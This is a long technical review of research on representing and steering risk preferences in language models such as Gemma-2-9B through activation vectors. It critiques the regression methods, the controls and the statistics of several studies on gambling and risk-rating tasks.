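Two unrelated vectors of this length would rarely have a correlation further from zero than about 0.03, so 0.04 is very weak agreement, while 0.64 is far beyond chance. Even at layer 41, though, each vector accounts for only about two-fifths of the variation in the other (0.64² ≈ 0.41). The −0.63 at layer 1 is stranger than no correlation would be, because pushing the model along one vector largely means pushing it backwards along the other, although both are supposed to point towards gambles that Gemma likes. The first layers have done little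 to combine the percentages and dollar amounts in the prompt, so the regressions there may be picking up different superficial features of the text, but the correlations alone can't confirm that.

Later layers hold more processed information, so a direction for how good the gamble is could plausibly emerge there, and both regressions could recover it. A less interesting possibility is that both vectors capture the difference between activations that lead to a favourable word and those that lead to an unfavourable one, since the last layers prepare the next word and the model was about to produce a word for how appealing the gamble is.

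### What would count as a good match

A regression with more coefficients than gambles can fit those gambles closely without predicting new ones well, so its predictions for new gambles are a better test. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple regressions on activations, to predict the utilities implied by a model's own preferences. The probes' accuracy on test items improved with the size of the model. Zhu and colleagues instead judge their vectors by the effect on Gemma's output, so it remains unclear how well their regressions predict new gambles.

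Researchers can apply the same check to formulas fitted to a model's choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted a range of utility formulas to models' choices between two lotteries, then tested each formula on choices left out of the fitting. The best formula predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those made by a reasoning model built on the same base model. Wang, Li and Chen warn against interpreting a fitted formula as a risk profile before checking that it predicts the model's choices.

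Predicting the heights of new gambles within the triangle would be an easy test. A new gamble will almost always have close neighbours among the old ones, and smoothing gives neighbouring gambles nearly equal heights. The prompt also states the percentages, so the activations must encode them in some form if the model understands the question. A regression could then predict almost any smooth surface over the triangle, including one from another model's choices. A vector fitted on gambles over $0, $50 and $100 would be much less likely to pass a test on other amounts by accident.

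Agreement between elicitation methods is a second kind of evidence, though researchers don't agree on which method to trust. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds a model's certainty equivalent from the point in a list of choices where the model switches from one option to the other. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asks the model for the amount directly, partly because GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the sure amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value. A vector that comes out much the same from choices, switching points or stated prices is less likely to depend on the quirks of one question, although methods can also agree because they share a flaw. In Gemma, the vectors from different methods agree moderately well in the late layers but not in the early ones.

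Steering needs a third property, which is that adding the vector changes the behaviour. Good prediction doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one coordinate contains the appeal of a gamble plus some unrelated noise, and another contains only the noise. The best predictor of appeal is the first minus the second, with weights (1, −1), because the subtraction removes the noise. But when appeal alone rises, only the first coordinate changes, so the model's state moves in the direction (1, 0). Regression weights for a quantity can therefore differ from the pattern that the quantity produces. In tests on truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best separated true from false answers shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as a simple difference of averages, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For positive and negative sentiment, the two worked about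 equally well. They tested neither Lasso nor risk, but their result is a reason not to assume that coefficients chosen for prediction are the best for steering.

The effect should also be reasonably specific to risk. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen report a "risk axis" in the activations that reliably orders models' lottery choices. Steering a model along this axis towards risk seeking also made it more patient, meaning it discounted future rewards less. Such an axis may represent something broader than risk, or, as they suggest, a model may link risk to patience internally.

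### Expected value as a rival explanation

A vector could pass all of these tests and still represent how much a gamble pays on average. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Zhu and colleagues don't report testing it.

Suppose a chooser considers only expected value, which makes it risk-neutral by definition, and its odds of picking one gamble over another double with every extra $10 of expected value. Its choices follow the Barker rule exactly, and they produce a map on which a sure $100 is 32 times as high as a sure $50 and 1,024 times as high as a sure $0. Lasso would select activations that track expected value, so the steering vector would contain nothing about risk.

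Adding a strong attitude to risk changes expected utilities surprisingly little. Take the cautious chooser from earlier, whose utility is the square root of the amount, and a bold one whose utility is the square of the amount. For gambles drawn evenly from the triangle, their expected utilities have a correlation of 0.87. Expected value alone accounts for 95% of the variation in the cautious chooser's utilities and 92% in the bold one's. The heights on a map from choices are a stretched version of such utilities, so the exact figures for the map would differ. But regressions on the same activations would tend to give the two choosers similar vectors, both pointing mainly towards more money, despite their opposite attitudes to risk.

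The four gambles in the toy example show how this can happen. The first coordinate is 1 for the two gambles with an expected value of $75 and −1 for the two with an expected value of $25. The second coordinate is 1 for the more spread-out gamble at each expected value. The chooser is risk-averse because it prefers the less spread-out gamble at each expected value. Lasso kept the first coordinate and removed the second, which is the only one that reflects this preference.

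How far this applies to Gemma depends on how closely its heights follow expected value. Its map has neither the straight contours of expected utility theory nor the fan of prospect theory, so the vector probably doesn't capture value alone. Regressing the heights on expected value would show how much of their variation it leaves unexplained. Results from other models suggest that the heights and expected value overlap heavily. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and on at most 10% of trials where it had the lower.

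The sign of the vector raises a related problem. The regression captures only which gambles Gemma favours, so a positive dose points towards those gambles. If Gemma is cautious, it favours the safer ones among gambles with equal expected value, but Zhu and colleagues expect a positive dose to make it bolder. That makes sense if the vector makes gambling in general seem more attractive, but this is different from changing how much uncertainty the model will accept for a given average payoff.

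Comparing gambles with the same expected value would remove the overlap. Each gamble below pays $50 on average, and the last three columns give the certainty equivalents for the cautious chooser, a risk-neutral chooser and the bold chooser.

| Gamble | Standard deviation | Cautious | Neutral | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for sure | $0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 12.5% $100, 75% $50, 12.5% $0 | $25 | $43 | $50 | $56 |
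| 50% $100, 50% $0 | $50 | $25 | $50 | $71 |

Now the cautious and bold choosers rank the gambles in opposite orders. An experimenter could collect choices only between gambles with the same expected value, repeat this at several expected values, and regress the resulting scores on the activations. A vector that predicted these scores could not be tracking expected value. With only three fixed outcomes, it could still be tracking the stated chance of $50, because at a constant expected value the spread increases exactly as that chance falls. The amounts would have to vary too. Wang and colleagues already generate lottery pairs with random numbers, and some of their pairs have equal expected values.

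In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 took the risk-free option every time they had to choose between options with identical expected values. A written explanation from the tests describes this as "a natural tie-breaker". But a tie-breaker may be a preference so weak that the model would abandon it for one extra cent. To measure the preference's strength, an experimenter has to raise the gamble's expected value until the model switches. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* does this, then divides the resulting risk premium by the spread of the bet so that bets of different sizes can be compared.

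The same overlap can arise outside the triangle. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses a choice between 50 tokens for sure and a 50% chance of n tokens, with n between 10 and 180. A risk-neutral chooser gambles when n is above 100, so a direction that only separated gambling from playing safe in this task could be a direction for large prizes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar problem. A direction in the activations predicted the size of a model's wagers, but the relationship almost disappeared when the analysis controlled for features of the prompts.

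Even if all the gambles had equal expected values, a regression across them could find only activations that vary from one gamble to the next, such as those for value, spread or appeal. It would miss risk aversion, which is a trait of the chooser and stays the same while the gambles change. To find activations that accompany boldness itself, an experimenter has to keep the situation constant and compare bolder responses with more cautious ones. Leng and Nguyen do this with contrasting prompts that elicit risk-averse or risk-seeking answers. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, use a model's own bets in a game of many rounds. They score each bet by its size relative to the usual bet at the same balance and round number, then subtract the average activations of the lowest-scoring quarter of bets from those of the highest-scoring quarter.

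## Did the vector change the model's choices, risk ratings and text?

Zhu and colleagues tested their vectors on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in three tasks. The model chose between gambles, rated how risky certain activities are, and finished sentences about the same activities. In each task they compared the vector from choices with the vectors from prices and words. All three vectors have length 1, so a given dose moves the activations the same distance whichever vector is used.

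### Four pairs of options

The choice task consisted of four pairs, one for each part of the fourfold pattern.

| Risky option | Sure option | Expected value of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | win $3,000 | $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | lose $3,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | −$5 |

The prompt labels the options A and B and asks Gemma to select one. Zhu and colleagues read its choice from the rescaled probabilities of the two letters, for each vector at each layer and at doses between −900 and +900. They summarised the effect in a steerability score:

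Steerability = ¼ · Σ (p_positive(z_i) − p_negative(z_i))

Here p_positive(z_i) is the probability that Gemma takes the risky option in pair i at a positive dose, and p_negative(z_i) is the same probability at a negative dose of equal size. A vector that raised this probability from 40% to 70% in every pair would score 0.3. Because the score is an average, a large change in only one pair can produce a similar result. For example, a vector that raised the probability from 0% to 100% in one pair and had no effect on the other three would score 0.25.

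At the largest doses, the score peaked at layer 41 for the vector from words and at layer 39 for the other two, at or near the end of Gemma's 42 layers. Even at its best layer, the vector from words had little effect on choices. The vectors from choices and from prices made Gemma gamble more than usual at positive doses and less at negative ones, as intended. Zhu and colleagues show these shifts in a chart, without a statistical test, and call both vectors effective without ranking them.

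The four pairs also allow a partial check, which Zhu and colleagues don't make, on whether the vectors represent how much a gamble pays instead of how risky it is. If a positive dose made Gemma give more weight to expected value, it should choose the 80% chance of winning $4,000 more often, because that option pays $200 more on average than the sure one, and the 80% chance of losing $4,000 less often, because that option loses $200 more on average. Choices in the two 5% pairs shouldn't change, because the options have equal expected values. The rise and the fall would roughly cancel, giving a score near zero, unless Gemma's rate of choosing one of the 80% gambles started so close to 0% or 100% that it had no room to move. If the dose instead made every option look better by the same amount, no choice would change. A clearly positive score is therefore evidence against both kinds of pure value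 vector.

The vector may encode a preference for large numbers instead of boldness. In all four pairs, the risky option has the bigger dollar figure ($4,000 against $3,000, or $100 against $5). The gambles that Gemma favoured when it produced its map probably had a high chance of $100, the largest sum on offer there, so the vector could easily have picked up this preference. It would increase gambling in every pair, for losses as well as gains, just as boldness would. Stating the sure amount in cents would separate the two explanations, because $5 would become 500 cents, a bigger number than the gamble's 100 dollars.

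### Boldness or the letter "A"

In Zhu and colleagues' example prompt for this task, option A is the 5% chance of $100 and option B is the sure $5. They shuffled the order of the gambles when they collected Gemma's 3,000 choices, but they don't say they swapped the options here. If the risky option was always A, anything that made Gemma more likely to answer "A" would have counted as risk-seeking.

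This worry is greater because the best layers are so late. After the last layer, a model computes each token's score by multiplying the residual stream h by a fixed list of numbers u for that token. Adding c·v at that point changes the gap between the scores of "A" and "B" by

c · v · (u_A − u_B)

This expression doesn't depend on the prompt, so the push has the same sign whether the question is about gambling or geography. Its size varies somewhat because Gemma rescales the residual stream before computing the scores. At layer 39 the expression is only approximate, since the few remaining layers can still transform the vector. A negative dose reverses the push, so a push towards one letter would produce opposite effects at opposite doses, a result that is normally reassuring.

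This matters for the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which took the risky option with 100% probability in all four pairs, with no noticeable difference from any of the vectors. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why positive doses did nothing, but negative doses could still have lowered the probability. Their effect could have been hidden only if the model favoured the risky option so heavily that even a strong push left it near 100%. For example, if "A" leads "B" by 12 points of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities), its probability is 99.999%, and a push of 5 points the other way still leaves it at 99.9%. Kocielnik and colleagues repeat their analyses in log-odds, where a push of that size would be obvious.

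It is odd for a model to gamble 100% of the time, as reported, including on the pair where gambling costs $200 more on average. Ouyang and colleagues had found Gemma-2-2B so cautious that it staked little or nothing on a favourable bet. The steered model may simply have answered "A" to every question, which would produce the 100% if the risky option was always A. Swapping the labels would settle this for both models. If the vectors increase willingness to take risks, they should still push the model towards the risky option when its letter changes.

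### How much would any vector have done?

Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same four pairs on which they reported the effect, which inflates the measured effect of any vector. If a vector had no real effect and its score varied at random from layer to layer, the best of 42 independent scores would still be about 2.2 standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores, so the true inflation would be smaller. The vector from words had the same advantage and still had little effect, so the selection alone doesn't explain why the other two did better. Choosing the layer on one set of gambles and measuring the effect on another would remove the problem.

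Zhu and colleagues don't report a random-direction control like the one Kocielnik and colleagues use, so it's unclear how far an arbitrary vector of the same length would have moved Gemma's choices. The vector from words had little effect, but it isn't a substitute for this control. Lasso tends to concentrate a vector's length in a few coordinates, whereas a difference of averages spreads it over thousands. Pushing one coordinate by 900 may disturb a model more than pushing thousands by a little each, so a fair random vector would need to be about as concentrated as the vector being tested.

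Rescaling the two letters' probabilities can also hide damage to the model. If strong steering left "A" with a 2% chance of being the next word and "B" with 1%, the rescaled figures would be 67% and 33%, and a model close to producing nonsense would appear moderately risk-seeking. In *Representation Without Control*, steering a newer Gemma model disrupted the format of a fair number of its answers. Reporting the two letters' combined probability would reveal such damage.

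With four gambles and one steerable model, even a well-controlled result would say little about other stakes, other wordings or other models.

### Ratings of 150 events

In the second task, Gemma rated 150 real-world events from 1 (not at all risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The events came from a collection by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia and included passing off someone else's work as your own, betting on horses, drinking heavily, bungee jumping and trusting a stranger with personal information. Zhu and colleagues again used probabilities, this time those Gemma gave to the digits 1 to 7. For example, if Gemma puts 60% on 5 and 40% on 6, its average rating is 5.4.

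This time the best layers were 2 for the vector from words, 28 for the one from prices and 8 for the one from choices. Zhu and colleagues ran separate analyses of variance for positive and negative doses, testing whether the ratings differed by method and by size of dose, and whether the effect of dose size differed between methods (the interaction). All of these differences were significant at p < 0.01. At positive doses, the results were F(2,298) = 1,717 for method, F(4,596) = 2,503 for dose and F(8,1192) = 1,508 for the interaction. At negative doses, the corresponding F values were 265, 833 and 284. The F values were similarly large for the 2B model, whose ratings could be steered although its choices could not.

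They then compared the methods two at a time, using t-tests paired by event. Each table cell names the more effective vector and gives the t value, with 149 degrees of freedom.

| Model and sign of dose | Choices against prices | Choices against words | Prices against words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, positive | choices, 2.41 | choices, 88.95 | prices, 38.90 |
| 9B, negative | choices, 16.07 | choices, 11.40 | words, 16.70 |
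| 2B, positive | choices, 55.63 | choices, 35.35 | words, 27.22 |
| 2B, negative | choices, 100.00 | choices, 11.47 | words, 89.19 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the vectors matched to behaviour, built from choices and from prices, consistently outperformed the vector built from words in all three tasks. Their own tests contradict this for ratings, where the vector from prices lost to the vector from words in three of the four comparisons and only the vector from choices won every time.

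The advantage over the word lists seems to depend on measuring preferences through choices. Both behavioural vectors come from the same activations and the same regression, so if matching behaviour to activations were enough to produce a good steering vector, both should have beaten the word lists. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues treat the price method as a baseline that self-alignment beats, but in their closing discussion they count it as a case of self-alignment. The ratings fit the first description better.

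The narrowest win is also weaker than the paper reports. It gives p < 0.01 for t(149) = 2.41, but that holds only for a one-sided test. The two-sided p-value is about 0.017, or about 0.05 after correcting for three comparisons. The vectors from choices and from prices were therefore close to a tie on the 9B model at positive doses.

The other t values are very large, but they measure how consistent a difference is across events, not its size in points on the scale. Dividing t by the square root of 150 gives the average difference in standard deviations, which is 0.2 for a t of 2.41 and 7.3 for a t of 88.95. A gap that varies so little between events could mean that Gemma reassessed every event in much the same way, but it could equally mean that the vector made Gemma readier to give low or high numbers whatever the question. Asking for ratings from 1 to 7 of something unrelated to risk, such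 as how long each activity takes, would help distinguish these explanations.

The tests also don't cover every source of chance. They treat the 150 events as a sample, so they indicate whether the result would hold for similar events. But the vector comes from a single chain of choices, and another run would produce a somewhat different vector. The tests can't show how much that would change the ranking of the methods.

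The ratings measure risk perception, so even a reliable shift in them isn't a shift in risk preference. A vector that carried only the willingness to accept risk should not change them. The large effect on ratings therefore suggests that the vector carries something broader, perhaps a general sense of good and bad. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to make a model less reckless, but it should concern anyone who wants an adviser to take more risk while still reporting the dangers accurately.

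### Does Gemma perceive risk before it decides?

With all three vectors, steering worked best at earlier layers for ratings than for choices. Zhu and colleagues connect this order with psychological evidence that people perceive before they decide. But the gap between the best layers for ratings and choices varies greatly. It is 39 layers with the vector from words, 31 with the vector from choices, and only 11 with the vector from prices.

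Layer 28 is two-thirds of the way through the network. If Gemma had estimated the risk in the first eight layers or so, the best place to change that estimate should be earlier than layer 28. The result for the vector from prices therefore fits the weaker claim that ratings respond best somewhere before the last few layers.

The 2B model offers no better support. Its best layers for ratings were 3 for the vector from words and 15 for the vectors from choices and prices. Zhu and colleagues describe these as similar in relative depth to the 9B model's. The 2B model has 26 layers, so this is about right for the vectors from words and prices. But the best layer for the vector from choices was about a fifth of the way through the 9B model and more than halfway through the 2B model. The 2B model's choices didn't respond to steering, so it has no best layer for decisions to compare.

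Inferring a sequence of mental steps from these numbers has a more basic problem, which is that each layer's vector comes from a separate regression. A layer may come out best because the model handles risk there, or because the regression happened to find a more useful direction there. The vector from choices worked best on the 9B model's ratings at layer 8. But the vectors from choices and from prices are strongly opposed at layer 1 and almost unrelated at layer 10, so around that depth the two measures of the same preference give different directions for risk-taking.

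Gemma also answers with letters when choosing and digits when rating. Numbering the gambles and having Gemma rate events with letters would show whether the difference between early and late layers reflects perception versus decision or the answer format. Injecting the same vector at different layers would separate the effect of the layer from the quality of its vector, at least among layers that represent information in similar ways.

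### Finishing a sentence

For the third task, Zhu and colleagues had Gemma continue a prompt consisting of "I think" followed by one of the 150 events. They injected each vector at the final layer at every new token, then drew word clouds of the resulting text. Positive doses of the vector from choices produced more phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense", while negative doses produced more disapproval, including "wrong" and "never right".

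The individual examples in the paper, all at the largest doses, are more mixed. The vector from choices worked as intended on taking an extra cable television connection without paying, which Gemma called "not ethical" at −900 and "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts at +900. On cheating in an exam, the same vector gave "is wrong" at −900 and "a very bad idea" at +900, followed by a warning that cheating harms learning in the long run. The +900 answer doesn't sound more willing to take risks. The vector from prices had the opposite of its intended effect on riding a motorcycle, which was "absolutely amazing" when the model was steered toward caution and "rewarding but risky" when it was steered toward risk.

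The reversal may have occurred because the vectors from choices and from prices made mild wording more likely than emphatic wording, which would tone down praise for motorcycles as well as criticism of theft. Three of the six positive completions with these vectors contain "slightly", and none of the negative ones do. Two of the three negative completions with the vector from prices contain "absolutely". This effect could come from the prompt behind both vectors, which asked for one word of appeal, so Gemma may well have been preparing a word of degree. The vector from choices fits this explanation less well, since two of its three positive completions contain "very". These examples are too few to test the explanation, but a count of such words over all 150 events could.

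The final layer is also a poor place to look for a change in judgement, because a vector added there raises the scores of certain words and lowers those of others at every step, and the words are the same whatever the event. It can affect what Gemma computes next only through the words Gemma has already written. A fixed bonus for "slightly" and a fixed penalty for "wrong" could produce word clouds that look like a milder attitude to risk. The text task is the weakest evidence of the three, since Zhu and colleagues offer the clouds as a visual illustration and don't score the completions. Readers who didn't know the dose could rate how much danger each completion conveys and, separately, how emphatic it is.

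### One vector or three

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They call for more theoretical and mechanistic work to connect preferences inferred from behaviour with the corresponding activations. They also note that success depends heavily on the choice of layer, and that finding the best one remains an open problem. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

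The dependence on layers also weakens their claim in the introduction that the modified preferences transfer to tasks far removed from the original choices. For the vector from choices, they used layer 39 for the gambles, layer 8 for the ratings and the final layer for the text. These are three different vectors, and two of the three layers were found by searching for the one that worked best on the task. The method carried over from one task to the next, but no single vector at a fixed layer did. The headline results therefore don't show how steering Gemma at layer 39 to take more risks with money would affect its view of bungee jumping. A direct test would choose the vector, layer and dose on gambles alone, then apply the same injection while the model rates events and writes.

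## Can a direction that reveals risk fail to change it?

Zhu and colleagues shifted Gemma's choices by adding to its activations a vector fitted to predict which gambles it favours. But two later studies of bets both found directions that tracked a variable relevant to risk and yet had little or no effect when added to the activations.

A model's behaviour may vary with the prompt, for instance if it bets more after reading that it has just lost money. This doesn't guarantee that a formula fitted to its activations can tell whether the prompt described a loss. Even if the formula can, which shows that the activations contain that variable, adding the formula's direction to them may not change the bet, just as moving a speedometer's needle by hand doesn't speed up the car.

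*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes a strict test of the last claim. The experimenter shifts the activations until the formula gives the value it would have in a different situation, then checks whether the model acts as it should in that situation.

### Paper losses and realised losses

An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when she sells them. The economist Alex Imas found that people took more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones. The usual explanation is that people keep mental accounts. While an account is open, they judge the next gamble together with the loss so far, so a bet that could bring them back to even looks especially attractive. Selling closes the account, and they judge the next gamble on its own.

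In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett looked for this effect in 25 language models. They described paper or realised gains and losses to each model, then asked it for a next wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Across more than 50,000 responses, the models' choices varied systematically with the outcome described, but not in the way people's do. For example, the models wagered more after larger realised losses than after smaller ones, whereas people would have become more careful. The main analysis compared outcomes within the paper and realised groups, so it doesn't directly show how a model's bets differ after paper and realised losses of the same size.

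### Reading the distinction and steering with it

Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They built a contrastive vector from 756 matched pairs of prompts by subtracting the average layer 18 activation for paper outcomes from the average for realised ones. To test it on a new pair, they projected both prompts' activations onto the vector and checked whether the realised prompt scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

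| New prompts | Pairs | Realised prompt scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Validation prompts | 756 | 91.1% |
| Prompts that ask for a bet or an investment | 324 | 80.6% |
| Validation-style prompts written by DeepSeek | 28 | 92.9% |
| Betting and investment prompts written by DeepSeek | 12 | 75.0% |

The vector carries over to new prompts, but less well to those that ask for a decision, where the average gap between the two scores was a third as large.

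If Gemma relied on this score when it bet, pairs with a larger gap in score should also have a larger gap in bets. But the correlation between the two gaps was 0.072 for wagers and 0.001 for risk levels.

To test steering, Walsh and Barkett added the vector at layer 18, only at the last token, on 648 prompts that asked for a bet or an investment. A positive dose pushes towards "realised" and a negative one towards "paper". The table gives the average change from the unsteered answers.

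| Dose | Change in wager (francs) | Change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. The average wager rose slightly when the researchers steered the model in either direction, and they consider this lack of a reversal the clearest evidence that the vector doesn't control risk-taking.

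The evidence that the vector had no effect is weaker for risk levels than for wagers. Risk levels fell steadily from the most negative dose to the most positive, as they would if the vector made the model more cautious, as people are after a realised loss. But the changes are smaller than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the study gives no intervals for them, so they may be noise.

The doses may also have been too small. On the betting and investment prompts, the scores of realised and paper prompts differed by 137 on average. If that gap was measured along the same unit-length vector, a dose of −50 moved the activations only about a third of the way from "realised" to "paper", and only the largest positive dose covered the full distance. At −50, about a third of the answers also did not contain exactly two numbers as instructed. Three models had written the prompts, and these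 failures were concentrated in one model's prompts, so the answers left after dropping the unusable ones may not represent the full set.

Even if steering had no effect at all on Gemma's bets, the vector might have failed to change whatever Gemma uses to distinguish final outcomes from open ones, or it might have changed this without affecting the bets because they don't depend on that distinction. To find out, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario "realised" or "paper". It chose "realised" for 14.0% of scenarios without steering, 19.8% at a dose of +100 and 12.0% at −100. These shifts are in the expected direction but small, so the vector seems to have had little effect even on the judgement most closely related to it. This check used a slightly different version of the vector and accidentally repeated the instruction in some prompts. The study also covers only one layer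 and one token position, so steering at another might still have worked.

### Slot machines and the freedom to change the stake

In the NeurIPS 2026 version of their gambling study, Lee and colleagues had six models play a slot machine, starting with $100. The machine wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet loses ten cents on average and the best policy is to stop at once. When the stake was fixed at $10, at most 3.1% of any model's games ended in bankruptcy. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% of games did, depending on the model.

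A further test on Llama-3.1-8B traced the increase to letting the model choose its stake again every round. The bankruptcy rate was 85% when it could do this, compared with 2% when the stake was fixed at $70 and 5% when the model chose its stake only once. Its average bet was less than half as large when it could choose every round, so it went bankrupt by continuing to play after losses, not by betting more at a time.

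### Predicting the bet from the activations

Lee and colleagues then studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had steered. The models played the slot machine, an investment game with a choice of gambles, and a "mystery wheel" whose odds the prompts never gave in numbers. The researchers tried to predict three behaviors from the activations just before each decision: the share of its balance that the model bet, how much that share rose after a loss (loss chasing), and whether the model bet at least half its balance (extreme betting).

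The same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance, since $10 is 10% of $100 but half of $20. The researchers therefore first used a separate model to make predictions from the balance and the round number, and subtracted those predictions. They then used an SAE to convert the activations at layer 22 into features, kept the 200 most closely related to each habit, and fitted a ridge regression. Ridge shrinks the coefficients by penalising their squares but, unlike Lasso, doesn't set them to zero. The table shows R², the proportion of variation that the regression explained in games it had not been fitted to. A negative R² means that the regression's predictions were worse than guessing the average every time.

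| Model and game | Share bet | Loss chasing | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 0.167 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, investment | 0.203 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, wheel | 0.072 | 0.107 | −0.022 |
| Llama, slot machine | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.036 |
| Llama, investment | 0.268 | 0.021 | 0.307 |
| Llama, wheel | 0.070 | 0.145 | 0.027 |

Most of these values are above chance, but they are low, and the habit that is easiest to read from the activations differs from game to game. The activations did add some information to the record of play. On Gemma's slot machine, basic facts about the game explained 14% of the variation in bet share, and adding the SAE features raised this to 20%. When the researchers started from a fuller record of 65 variables, the features added less, between 0.2 and 4.4 percentage points depending on how the data were divided.

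They also fitted a readout for each game that separated rounds ending in bankruptcy from rounds where the model chose to stop. On Gemma, a readout from one game often worked on another. For example, the slot machine's readout ranked a random bankruptcy round above a random stopping round on the wheel 92% of the time. This transfer suggests that the games' risk signals were related, even though the weights for different games were nearly at right angles, with cosines of about 0.04 in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction.

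The two results are compatible, because the angle between two sets of weights does not depend on how much the activations vary in each direction. For example, the weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) also have a cosine of 0.04. If the first coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 20, the other two have a standard deviation of 1, and all three vary independently, the two readouts have a correlation of 0.94, because nearly all the variation in both comes from the first coordinate.

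In Gemma, that shared part may just be the balance, which is low when a game ends in bankruptcy. When Lee and colleagues removed the balance from Gemma's activations, an axis derived from two games no longer beat random directions on the third. In Llama, the axis still beat them by a small margin.

### Changing the bet

To change the bets, Lee and colleagues used a behaviour-built direction, the difference described earlier between the model's activations on unusually large bets and on unusually small ones. They scored each bet by comparing the share of the balance it used with the usual share for that balance and round number. For example, if models with $40 left in round eight usually bet a quarter of their balance, a $20 bet is 50% and scores 25 percentage points above normal. They scaled the direction to length 1 at each layer and built it without the 500 games they used for testing.

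They added it at six consecutive layers, 16 to 21 in Gemma and 14 to 19 in Llama. They chose these layers by searching for where it changed bets most. They added it at every token of the prompt and answer. One unit of dose was 3% of the typical length of the activation vector at that layer, and doses ran from −3 to +3.

In Gemma, each unit of steering raised the bet by 4.6% of the balance. That slope was 4.4 standard deviations above the average for 20 random directions of the same size. In Llama, the effect at the highest dose was 4.0 standard deviations above the random average, though that average came from only five directions.

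The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing the activations' component along the direction. The average share of the balance bet fell from 6.6% to 2.8% in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama. This is stronger evidence than the increase alone, because it suggests that the models' normal betting depends on activity along this direction. The size of the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much it depends on that activity, since removing half of the component lowered Gemma's bets as far as removing all of it.

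The direction from the SAE readout barely changed the bet. In Gemma it raised the bet by 0.8% of the balance per unit of dose, well within the range produced by random directions, and deleting it had no significant effect in either model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that reveals risk differs from the one that determines the bet.

A result in their appendix contradicts the broad claim that readouts cannot change bets. When they predicted the same habit by ridge regression on the raw activations, without the SAE, the resulting direction did change Gemma's bets, from 3.4% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They attribute the first readout's failure to the SAE features. The evidence for the raw-activation direction is weaker than for the behaviour-built one because they did not compare it with a random direction.

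### Does the direction carry over to other games?

To test transfer in Gemma, Lee and colleagues used four directions: one for larger slot-machine bets, one for choosing riskier investments, one for spinning the wheel instead of stopping, and one shared by all three. They added each direction in each game, having used the angles between the directions to predict whether risk-taking would rise or fall. They set aside two of the twelve combinations in advance as too uncertain. Seven of the other ten went as predicted, one fewer than the eight they had required.

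All three failures were on the wheel. Lee and colleagues point out that Gemma already spun in 82% of rounds, which left little room for an increase. That can't be the whole explanation, because the slot-machine direction raised spinning on the wheel by 3.4 standard deviations relative to random directions, in one of the combinations they had set aside, while the wheel's own direction raised it by only 0.3.

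The direction that increased Gemma's slot-machine bets also made it choose risky investments less often, as predicted. The shared direction increased risky investments and reduced slot-machine bets. Even within the investment game, the directions for choosing riskier options and for staking more money were largely opposed, with a cosine of −0.67. Gemma therefore seems to have no single direction for boldness across these games, much as Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk seeking in people. In Llama, the slot-machine direction worked as intended in its own game, but the investment and wheel directions had the reverse of their intended effects in theirs.

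### Why reading and steering come apart

Reading and steering depend on different properties of a direction v. It reads a variable well if the projection v·h rises and falls with the variable from prompt to prompt. If we add c·v to the activations, the output changes by roughly

c · (g · v)

where g lists how sensitive the output is to each coordinate of h. A regression uses the activations and the variable to be predicted, but it has no information about g. Nothing in the fitting makes g·v large.

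Regression weights can even favour directions that have no effect on the output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse this by breaking the activations into components that vary without being correlated with each other. Ridge regression gives each component the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the variable being predicted, σ² is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their unpenalised weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

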